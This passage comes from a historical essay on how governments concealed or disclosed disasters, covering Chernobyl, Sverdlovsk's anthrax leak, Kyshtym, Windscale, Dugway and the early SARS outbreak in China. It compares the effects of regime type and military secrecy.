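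The KGB, the Soviet security service, had informers at the station. Fesenko (1973), who headed its office for the Kyiv region, reported faulty concrete and reinforcement. Klockko (1978), writing from the local district, reported further violations in *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station*. In February 1979 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, warned the party's Central Committee in *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979) that defects at reactor 2 could cause accidents. Some pillars were as much as 100 millimetres out of line. Historians who introduce an online edition of Andropov's report write that the Central Committee filed it away. That may be too harsh, since the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a report by one of the committee's departments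 a month later.

These building defects played no known part in the explosion of reactor 4. The KGB reports show that party leaders had a second source of information, which Mao's government had lacked during the Great Leap Forward. By 1984, according to Reason, the KGB was also describing technical flaws in the reactors. But its officers reported to the party, and part of their job was to keep such news from spreading. After the 1982 accident, they worked to suppress "panic" and "provocative rumors". LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, argues from the KGB's files that the agency gave finding enemies priority over reactor safety.

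### Eighteen days

The first reports to reach Moscow were false. The station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the party secretary responsible for energy that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. According to the first official report to the Politburo, described in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), staff were cooling the core and health officials considered an evacuation unnecessary. Some of this may have been honest confusion, since managers at Three Mile Island also took a day or more to accept how badly they had damaged their reactor. But Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist at the party newspaper *Pravda*, wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation levels in Pripyat, the town beside the station, had been clear within an hour, and that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

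The government in Moscow soon learned how serious the accident was and ordered an evacuation. On the afternoon of April 27, about 36 hours after the explosion, some 1,100 buses drove Pripyat's 45,000 to 49,000 residents out of the city. Most expected to return within days. The government had still announced nothing to the rest of the country or to its neighbours.

On the morning of April 28, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. Staff at first feared a leak at their own plant. Swedish scientists then used the wind direction and the mixture of radioactive elements to trace the material to the Soviet Union. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a notice of a few sentences. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that those affected were receiving help and that a government commission was at work.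 It did not mention radiation or the evacuation. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows from a declassified memo that the CIA had also missed the accident. The agency first heard of it from Sweden.

Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual, with children marching, although the wind had turned towards the city the day before. Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until his televised address on May 14.

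On May 12 a Politburo group heard in private that 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. The group's secret minutes from four days earlier record that the health ministry had raised the public's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied the minutes of both meetings in 1991, believes the new limits explain why hospitals then discharged so many patients. Many of the patients may only have been under observation, but nobody outside the government could check.

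The secrecy probably did the most harm through milk. Cows ate grass contaminated with radioactive iodine, which collects in children's thyroid glands and can cause cancer. The iodine has a half-life of eight days, so children who avoided fresh milk for a few weeks would have escaped much of the dose. Reason magazine quotes the physicists Alexander Shlyakhter and Richard Wilson, who reported that officials in south-eastern Belorussia, fearing panic, stopped private appeals to keep children off milk. The magazine also cites a 2024 analysis that attributes to the iodine about a quarter of 19,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident.

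Sweden published its measurements and restricted some foods, but a Swedish report that Savranskaya summarises found that people were often dissatisfied because the advice changed and the units were confusing. Residents near Three Mile Island had made similar complaints. Openness gave people in both countries a chance to protect themselves, even though the information was unclear.

### From Vienna to INSAG-7

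Soviet specialists began arguing about the cause within days. On May 1 V. P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Aleksandrov, and blamed the design of the core and control rods. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government council that attributed the accident entirely to the operators. He had a direct interest in the council's verdict because his institute was the reactor's scientific adviser.

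The leadership heard a more balanced account. On July 3 Shcherbina told the Soviet Politburo that the staff's mistakes were the main cause but that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". He described both faults and warned that foreign inspectors would shun the reactor. According to an extract from the National Security Archive, another speaker that day said the reactor's weak spot "has been known for 15 years".

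In late August, Soviet experts presented their report to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They blamed the accident on an extremely improbable combination of violations by the operators. They also acknowledged part of the design problem, admitting that the reactor was hard to control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they did not disclose the rod effect, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted their account in a first report, INSAG-1.

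Some foreign scientists uncovered the omission when their own calculations could not reproduce the surge in power from the Soviet figures. They looked for an additional cause, which led them to the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. That year a Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison.

INSAG-7 reversed several charges against the operators. The Soviet experts had told the IAEA that the rules banned running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such ban existed. The rules also allowed the crew to switch off the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's approval. Running with too few rods did break the rules, though the crew could not have known how dangerous it was. The IAEA advisers wrote that their first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the design of the rods.

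The 1992 report INSAG-7 still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. It did not establish what had started the surge. According to the report, the rods had probably been decisive, but a pump failure or a burst channel could have set off much the same accident. Dyatlov, by then free, disputed parts of its technical account in Nuclear Engineering International.

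### Repairs and reform

The government repaired the remaining RBMKs quickly. Less than six weeks after the explosion, it announced plans to put more neutron-absorbing material in the cores and to stop operators from fully withdrawing the control rods. Engineers later redesigned the rods, cut their insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds, and added a separate set that could stop the reaction in about 2.5 seconds. The stations also switched to more highly enriched fuel. Shcherbina admitted to the Politburo that the changes would make the reactors less economical, and proposed starting no new RBMK stations. Several of the modified reactors still run in Russia.

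The speed of these repairs is an argument for concentrated authority, since no owner or court could delay them. But the Shteynberg commission found that engineers had proposed the main technical changes before the accident, which counts against the Soviet system. Institutions changed more slowly. In 1991 the commission reported that the country still had no law on nuclear power and that no organisation was fully responsible for a station's safety.

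The accident led the IAEA's members to adopt the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986. The convention requires a state to promptly report any accident that could spread harmful amounts of radiation across its borders, which the Soviet Union had failed to do in April. The Soviet government signed it immediately.

Chernobyl also made the Soviet Union more open, though not immediately. A 1987 order classified information on contamination, and a 1988 order forbade doctors to link any illness to radiation, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Datesman's chapter on nuclear accidents. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev to protest that officials were obstructing an engineer's book about the disaster. By 1989 clean-up workers were trying to form an independent association. Gorbachev later called the accident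 perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. That view is convenient for him, since his own reforms contributed to the collapse, as did the failing economy and national independence movements. But the Shteynberg commission's criticism of the designers would have been hard to publish in 1986.

### How many people died

Two workers died in the explosion or within hours, and 28 firefighters and station staff died of radiation sickness over the next three months. Estimates of the eventual toll run from a few thousand to nearly a million. A 2005 United Nations study attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation by then and projected about 4,000 in total among the most exposed groups. Researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Greenpeace estimated 200,000 deaths from 1990 to 2004, and a later report it helped fund put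 the total at 985,000.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different populations. The United Nations study covered several hundred thousand heavily exposed people, while the cancer agency's projection included hundreds of millions of Europeans who received tiny doses. Most such projections assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Some scientists think that very small doses do no harm, while others, including Datesman, suspect that long exposure to them is worse than the standard models predict. Researchers cannot settle the dispute by counting cases, because a few thousand extra cancers across a continent are too few to detect among all the others.

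The highest figures come from comparing death rates in contaminated and cleaner areas and attributing the difference to radiation. Smoking, drinking, poverty and the turmoil of the Soviet collapse also raised death rates, so this method probably overstates the toll by a wide margin. The ban on linking illnesses to radiation made Soviet medical records less useful for checking any estimate.

### The comparison with Three Mile Island

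The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the two accidents in *Nexus* (2024) to contrast how democratic and totalitarian systems handle information. The contrast is sound on disclosure. A local radio station broke the American story within five hours, while the Soviet public waited more than two and a half days for a few vague sentences, released after Sweden had asked questions. A Soviet editor who heard of the accident could not have published it without permission.

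The two governments differed less in how they protected people nearby. Soviet authorities emptied Pripyat within two days, while the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children to leave only about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident began. The Soviet delay did more harm because the radiation in Pripyat was far more dangerous, but once the state decided to evacuate, it could move the whole town in an afternoon.

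Before Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, the Soviet and American systems failed in similar ways. In both countries engineers understood the fault, colleagues doubted that it mattered, and nobody changed the operators' instructions. The Soviet warnings went unheeded for ten years and the American ones for about eighteen months. Outsiders also had a better chance of raising the alarm in the United States, although Carlyle Michelson and James Creswell both tried and did not succeed in time.

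The difference in harm came mainly from the reactors. Boiling water increased the RBMK's power, whereas at Three Mile Island the chain reaction had stopped within seconds and only the fuel's leftover heat remained. The American reactor also had a containment building. An IAEA engineer told the *Los Angeles Times* that a similar building would probably have made a huge difference at Chernobyl, but it might not have survived the explosion, and the Shteynberg commission noted that nobody had studied the question seriously.

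Regime type may have influenced the reactor's design. Reason blames central planning, because containment would have raised costs by 25 to 30 percent and officials had a five-year plan to meet. Planners considered three reactor types for Chernobyl and chose the RBMK, which had the worst engineering and economic ratings, because its equipment was easier to obtain. One of the alternatives, the pressurised-water WWER-1000, came with a full containment building, and the Soviet Union built many elsewhere. Finland bought smaller Soviet pressurised-water reactors and added Western controls and containment. One-party rule therefore did not make an unsafe design inevitable, and democracies sometimes economised too, as Britain did when it ran gas-cooled power reactors without full containment buildings.

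The lack of outside review is easier to connect to the political system. The IAEA advisers judged that independent experts would surely have found the RBMK's faults. American citizens' groups had challenged their regulator at public hearings, which the Soviet Union did not hold. This American advantage was fairly new. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that neither country had an independent regulator when it licensed these reactors.

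Nygård and Dahl go too far in calling the accident unavoidable under authoritarian government. Volkov also called it inevitable, but for narrower reasons, including too little research on the reactor's core and a habit of ignoring contrary results. The Soviet government could have corrected those failings while remaining authoritarian. A limit on the number of fully raised control rods, which the chief designer had promised in 1984, might alone have prevented the explosion.

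## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and secret weapons programmes

Five days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people, about twice the immediate toll at Chernobyl. The government hid the cause for thirteen years. One-party rule made this easier, and so did the secrecy of the weapons programme that ran the plant. Accidents in British and American military programmes help to separate the effects of one-party rule from those of military secrecy.

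### A programme that broke a treaty

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed the worldwide ban that became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The British draft included inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them from the final text, as the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The convention therefore gave its members no right to inspect one another's laboratories.

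At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The work, which became illegal when the treaty took effect in 1975, occupied between 40 and 50 sites. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some, and Biopreparat, a new organisation posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran others. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the Soviet effort by far the largest such programme in any country.

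The plant that leaked, Compound 19 in the south of Sverdlovsk, belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not to Biopreparat. The difference became important in the 1990s, when foreigners gained access to Biopreparat's institutes but not to the military's.

### The leak and the story of the meat

The best-known account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek (born Kanatjan Alibekov), a former first deputy head of Biopreparat. He told the American documentary series Frontline that workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter and noticed the mistake soon afterwards. If he is right, people at the plant recognised the danger almost at once. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the military did not notify the civilian authorities, and hospitals were told only to expect some kind of infectious disease.

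The first victims fell ill on April 4, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11. The authorities then moved quickly. Medical teams disinfected patients' homes and gave their households antibiotics. About 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible for a vaccine received it. Police burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, and posters warned people not to eat it. Fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings. This makes little sense as a response to contaminated meat, so somebody in charge may have suspected that the infection had come through the air.

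The false explanation probably led to more deaths, though nobody can say how many. The victims had breathed in the anthrax on a single day, but many became ill weeks later. The case list in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) shows that at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill after tests had confirmed anthrax. If the army had told doctors when and where the leak occurred, they could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind instead of only to the households of the sick.

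The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records. In 1980 Soviet journals published the official version, in which farm animals had caught anthrax, probably from contaminated feed, and people had bought the meat from private sellers. One journal reported that two people had been tried and sentenced for selling it. The story was hard to refute because parts of it were true. Anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that April.

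Moscow responded to the leak by moving anthrax production elsewhere. Boris Yeltsin, then party chief in the Sverdlovsk region, later recalled that KGB chairman Yuri Andropov had telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the plant's production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had happened until he learned that the work had continued in another region. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took over the production of anthrax.

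### Doubts in the United States

A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany with ties to Soviet émigrés printed the first brief report in October 1979. By early 1980 it had named Sverdlovsk and estimated that a thousand people had died. American intelligence agencies re-examined their satellite images and intercepts from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

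In the U.S. State Department's 1980 *Intelligence Assessment*, an interagency committee judged it highly probable that the plant still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that the accident had involved weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence of current production.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical. Much of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. The US government also damaged its credibility during the 1980s by accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in South-East Asia with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Researchers including Meselson helped to show that the charge was unfounded.

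In 1986 Meselson met four of the Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to lecture to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and showed photographs of damaged intestines. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson called their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

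Meselson had also asked for more evidence, including interviews with survivors and a detailed study of the cases. American scientists could debate freely, but they could not expose the false story while the Soviet state controlled the patients, the autopsies and access to the city. The intelligence agencies, which were right about the leak, kept most of their evidence secret, so outside scientists could not check that either.

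### Defectors and the end of Soviet rule

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain and began to describe the whole system. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers that show how Soviet leaders reacted. In December they decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the matter was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that no accident had happened and that sharing information would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

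This was almost four years after Chernobyl, when Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness was well established. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in May. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told the US secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role uncertain before May 15, 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a misleading history of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. Leitenberg agrees that the military habitually lied to the Politburo, but argues that Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme when he denied it to Western leaders. Both accounts can be true if Gorbachev knew that the programme existed but not everything it did.

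Soviet journalists also began to investigate. In August 1990 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* traced the outbreak to a military plant and called for an inquiry. That December, a year before the Soviet Union collapsed, the government reportedly ordered its documents on the case destroyed.

Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the truth to President George Bush in February 1992. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had acknowledged "our military developments were the cause". When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, Yeltsin replied that nobody had asked. Alibek defected to the United States the same year and gave the West its fullest inside account of Biopreparat.

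### Mapping the victims against the wind

Yeltsin provided no documents to support his admission, and the chairman of his committee on biological disarmament soon cast doubt on it. Meselson provided better proof after he finally received permission to visit Sverdlovsk. He arrived in June 1992 with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors who had treated the victims in 1979.

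The team had to reconstruct the outbreak without the records the KGB had taken. They started from a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them. The researchers copied names and dates from gravestones, and Russian pathologists supplied notes on 42 autopsies. The pathologists had already concluded from their specimens that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team's final count was 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

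For 66 of these 77 patients, the researchers knew both the home and the workplace. They marked on a map where each person had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the marks fell in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six patients had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them into that strip.

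Five of the patients helped to establish the date. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for army reservists at a base beside Compound 19, and a diary showed that the classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2. Readings from the city's airport, held by an American research centre, show that the wind blew along the strip that Monday from before dawn until evening. It did not blow that way again before the first people fell ill, and for the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of readings. Six villages where livestock had died lay further along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres from the plant.

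Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, not along the path of a single day's wind. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the military plant on April 2. They could not explain why none of the dead was younger than 24, and they left open what the plant had been doing and how the leak happened. American weapons experts thought far more anthrax must have escaped than Meselson estimated. The amount mattered because the treaty allowed defensive research, which would need only small amounts. Alibek's testimony that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale supports the experts' view of the plant.

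### What stayed closed

In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British inspectors into its military biological sites. Talks about the terms ran from 1993 to 1996 but failed. Western aid programmes opened the sites of Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture, which had turned to civilian work, but the Ministry of Defence has never admitted foreign inspectors to its three main sites, including the one in Sverdlovsk.

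Russia also withdrew its admission. It took the official position that no offensive programme had ever existed, and made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry, said that his computer analysis pointed to sabotage. He also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

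The U.S. State Department (2025) asserts that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and still runs it, though the United States is Russia's adversary and has an interest in making the accusation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote more cautiously in their book that Russia might have kept part of the programme, but that the situation might also be better than feared. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the sites remain closed.

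Similar suspicions have arisen even at a civilian institute, a plague institute in Irkutsk, where a young researcher died on October 2, 2026, reportedly after dropping a test tube. Paul Josephson's *The Kremlin's problem with plague is nothing new* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) notes that the authorities called the illness pneumonia of unknown cause, although neighbours described a team in protective suits cleaning the researcher's flat. Russia's health agency says it found no trace of microbes connected with the researcher's work.

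### Kyshtym and Windscale, 1957

Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 allow a closer comparison of regimes, because both happened at sites that made plutonium for nuclear bombs. On September 29 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a closed Soviet complex near Kyshtym, in the Urals. On October 10 workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, discovered that a reactor's core was on fire.

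The Soviet government did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. In the two years after the accident, it moved about 10,000 villagers off contaminated land, mostly without telling them why. Western governments helped keep the secret. The CIA had reports of an accident within a few years but did not release them until 1977, after a Freedom of Information Act request. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

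The public knew about the Windscale fire within days. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, a precaution that officials in parts of the Soviet Union resisted after Chernobyl. On October 15 the Atomic Energy Authority announced an inquiry under the physicist Sir William Penney. The committee interviewed 37 people and finished its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on October 26. Neither of Windscale's two plutonium reactors ran again.

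The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the report. Cabinet papers described in the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* show that he ordered a rewritten version and that officials tried to recover every copy of the original. Parliament received a shorter government paper in November. Macmillan was negotiating to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. Richard Wakeford, editor of the journal that later reprinted the report, explains that Macmillan feared its clear account of the failings would endanger the talks. The two countries resumed cooperation in 1958.

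The full report became public in January 1988 under the British rule that opens most government papers after thirty years. An energy minister then told Parliament that the released papers contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard, 1988). If that were true, Macmillan would have had little reason to want every copy back. The government still withheld a small number of documents.

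Both governments kept secrets for about three decades to protect their weapons programmes. Britain withheld the full explanation of a fire that everyone knew about, while the Soviet Union concealed that an accident had happened. Geography partly explains the difference. Windscale stood among dairy farms, and the government could not ban their milk in secret, whereas the Soviet plant lay in a region closed to foreigners. But the Soviet state had closed that region, and its control of the press kept the villagers from publicising their removal.

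### The Dugway Proving Ground

In the 1960s the US Army tested chemical and biological weapons at Dugway, in the Utah desert. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep in a nearby valley fell ill, and most died. The Army at first denied responsibility. About a week later a senator from Utah published a Pentagon document confirming that an aircraft had sprayed nerve agent at Dugway the day before the sheep fell ill. The Army compensated the ranchers that year without accepting blame. In 1969 Congress restricted open-air tests after holding hearings.

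As at Windscale, the technical findings took much longer to emerge. Army scientists concluded in 1970 that nerve agent had killed the sheep, but the public did not see their report until a Salt Lake City newspaper obtained it in 1998. The CIA (2017) was still processing a request for records on the incident 49 years after the sheep died.

Dugway's next major failure went unnoticed for years. The proving ground supplied other laboratories with anthrax that it believed it had killed, so they could develop detectors and other defences. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that its sample was alive. The Pentagon announced the error within a week, and its investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live samples for about a decade. They eventually traced the material to nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. An Army inquiry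 blamed complacency among Dugway's managers.

This case involved little concealment but very poor detection. The recipients trusted Dugway's paperwork, and neither reporters nor members of Congress could ask about a fault that nobody had noticed. Once someone found the fault, it was disclosed much faster than in any of the earlier cases.

### Regime type and military secrecy

| Accident | What the government hid | How it came out | Time taken |
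|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | The accident itself | Official admission in 1989 | 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | The full inquiry report | Thirty-year rule, 1988 | 30 years |
| Dugway sheep, 1968 | The Army's finding on the cause | Newspaper report, 1998 | 30 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The cause of the outbreak | Yeltsin's admission in 1992 | 13 years |
| Dugway anthrax, to 2015 | Nothing significant, once found | Pentagon announcement | Days after discovery |

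Regime type alone does not determine how long a military secret lasts. Britain and the United States kept embarrassing technical findings from the public for about as long as the Soviet Union hid Kyshtym. The Sverdlovsk secret was shorter only because the Soviet Union collapsed, and even then Russia went back to denying the leak.

Secret work can escape the control of elected leaders too. Leitenberg describes an operation in which the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon ended the biological weapons programme, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that it continued in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The deception may have encouraged the Soviets to expand their own programme, although it does not appear in the surviving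 Central Committee papers, which date from 1986 onwards.

Military secrecy therefore explains much of the delay in all three countries, and might also cause delay in a secret state AI project. Regime type had more effect on whether a government could deny that anything had happened, or invent another cause and stick to it. Reporters, legislators and local farmers in Britain and the United States knew within days that something had gone wrong, and could press for answers. Émigrés, foreign intelligence agencies and defectors revealed the Soviet secrets, and officials admitted them only as the Soviet system was loosening or after it had collapsed.

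The treaty complicates this comparison. As Yazov understood, the Soviet government could not admit the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak without risking exposure of an illegal programme. Macmillan and the US Army had less to confess, and their accidents did not leave dozens of people dead within weeks. A democracy that had secretly broken the same treaty might also have lied for years, but it would have had to keep the secret through changes of government, without the power to stop bereaved families from talking to newspapers or suing.

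The people harmed fared differently. The Utah ranchers received compensation within months of losing their sheep. In April 1992, Yeltsin promised higher pensions to the families of those who died at Sverdlovsk, but according to Wampler and Blanton, the families had apparently still not received them in 2001.

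## SARS in China, 2002 to 2004

An epidemic tests the same chain of reporting as a technological failure. Like an engineer who notices a strange reading, a doctor who sees an unfamiliar illness has to report it to officials. The report must pass through several levels before anyone can warn other hospitals, and each official may have a reason to hold it back. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. The Chinese government concealed its extent for months, then contained it within about seven weeks. Afterwards it rebuilt the national reporting system to stop local officials from hiding outbreaks.

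### The secret report

The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002. Local doctors noticed the disease fairly early. Health workers in Guangdong were on the alert by mid-December, according to Yanzhong Huang's chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Experts who visited Heyuan on January 2 blamed a virus, and a team from the Ministry of Health in Beijing arrived in the province on January 20. A week later the investigators sent the provincial health bureau a report.

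The report was top secret, so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but most staff were on holiday for the Chinese New Year. The classification also prevented Guangdong from sharing the report with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong.

Chinese law encouraged this secrecy. Any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or reporter who disclosed an outbreak before then could face prosecution. A separate law listed the diseases that officials had to monitor and report. SARS was new, and the ministry did not add it to the list until mid-April 2003.

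On February 8 people in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, began sending text messages about a "deadly flu". Two days later a notice in the local media recommended vinegar fumes as a disinfectant, and shops in some cities sold out of vinegar. On February 11 provincial officials held a press conference, reported 305 cases and admitted that they had no effective drug. The city government announced the same day that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. After some reports questioned the official response, the province's propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on February 23. The health ministry had told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak around February 7, but the government shared little more with the WHO until April.

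Bad news was especially unwelcome because the Communist Party had chosen new leaders in November and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was to install a new government in March. Provincial officials also feared for the local economy. In late February a doctor from Guangzhou infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

Ignorance about the disease also did damage. The secret report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious or call for strict precautions, so sharing it would have helped less than one might expect. By the end of February, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 patients were health workers. Hospitals abroad also struggled to protect their staff. Health workers made up more than 40 percent of the patients in Canada and Singapore, according to the WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset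 of illness* (2015).

Chinese scientists were slow to identify the virus, partly because only one body, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), could legally hold samples. Researchers from other institutes travelled to Guangdong and came back without any. On February 18, after examining just two samples, China CDC's chief virologist announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium.

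### Beijing's uncounted patients

On March 2, the first SARS patient in northern China entered the army's No. 301 Hospital in Beijing, where doctors knew little about the disease. Health officials soon briefed the heads of the city's military hospitals but forbade them to publicise what they had heard while the Congress was meeting.

Probably no single office knew how many people in Beijing were ill. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the Ministry of Health until mid-April. The city government refused the ministry's help and hid the true situation from the party leadership. On April 2 the cabinet, chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, relied on a ministry briefing when it declared SARS under effective control. One-party rule had not produced a single chain of command, nor had it at Chernobyl, where one ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and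 another ran the station.

Openness also varied within China's one-party system. WHO experts who toured Guangdong in April found it ahead of Beijing at isolating patients, tracing infections and informing the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS*. Guangdong's case figures included patients in military hospitals.

On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced on television that Beijing had had 12 cases and 3 deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at the No. 301 Hospital, did not believe him. He telephoned colleagues at another military hospital, No. 309, and learned that it alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, of whom 7 had died. Jiang sent a signed statement to two television stations, but neither followed it up. Feng (2023) recounts in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91* that the statement eventually reached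 Susan Jakes, then a reporter in Beijing for the American magazine TIME. TIME published translated extracts online on April 8 in *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). Jiang told the magazine that hiding the figures would "only lead to more deaths".

Officials at first defended their figures. On April 9 a deputy health minister put Beijing's total at 22 and added, as quoted in a Hoover Institution analysis, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." WHO inspectors visited military hospitals the following week. According to doctors quoted in TIME's *Beijing Hoodwinks WHO Inspectors* (2003), No. 309 Hospital moved more than 40 patients to a hotel on its grounds hours before the visit, and a civilian hospital drove 31 infected employees around the city in ambulances until the inspectors had gone. The inspectors nevertheless called Jiang's allegations "very credible".

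A retired doctor also told the magazine that an internal ministry report listed 200 to 300 confirmed cases in Beijing, when the public figure was 37. If so, the ministry was by then hiding known cases as well as missing others. The epidemiologist Zeng Guang, who lectured China's top leaders on SARS that April, recalled in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that officials had the true total for Guangdong but not for Beijing.

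### The reversal

On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded prompt and accurate reports. Three days later the government announced 339 confirmed and 402 suspected cases in Beijing. The state broadcaster CCTV gave these figures in *Five people from overseas in Beijing confirmed to have SARS* (2003), under a headline that mentioned only the foreigners. CCTV's *Official explains rise of SARS cases in Beijing* (2003) reports that a senior health official blamed the jump on the difficulty of diagnosing a new disease and on poor communication among hospitals.

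Less than an hour after the press conference, the state news agency announced that Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, had lost their party posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. Both soon lost their government posts too. The day after the press conference, the government reported 109 more cases in Beijing and cut the week-long May holiday to one day to keep people from travelling.

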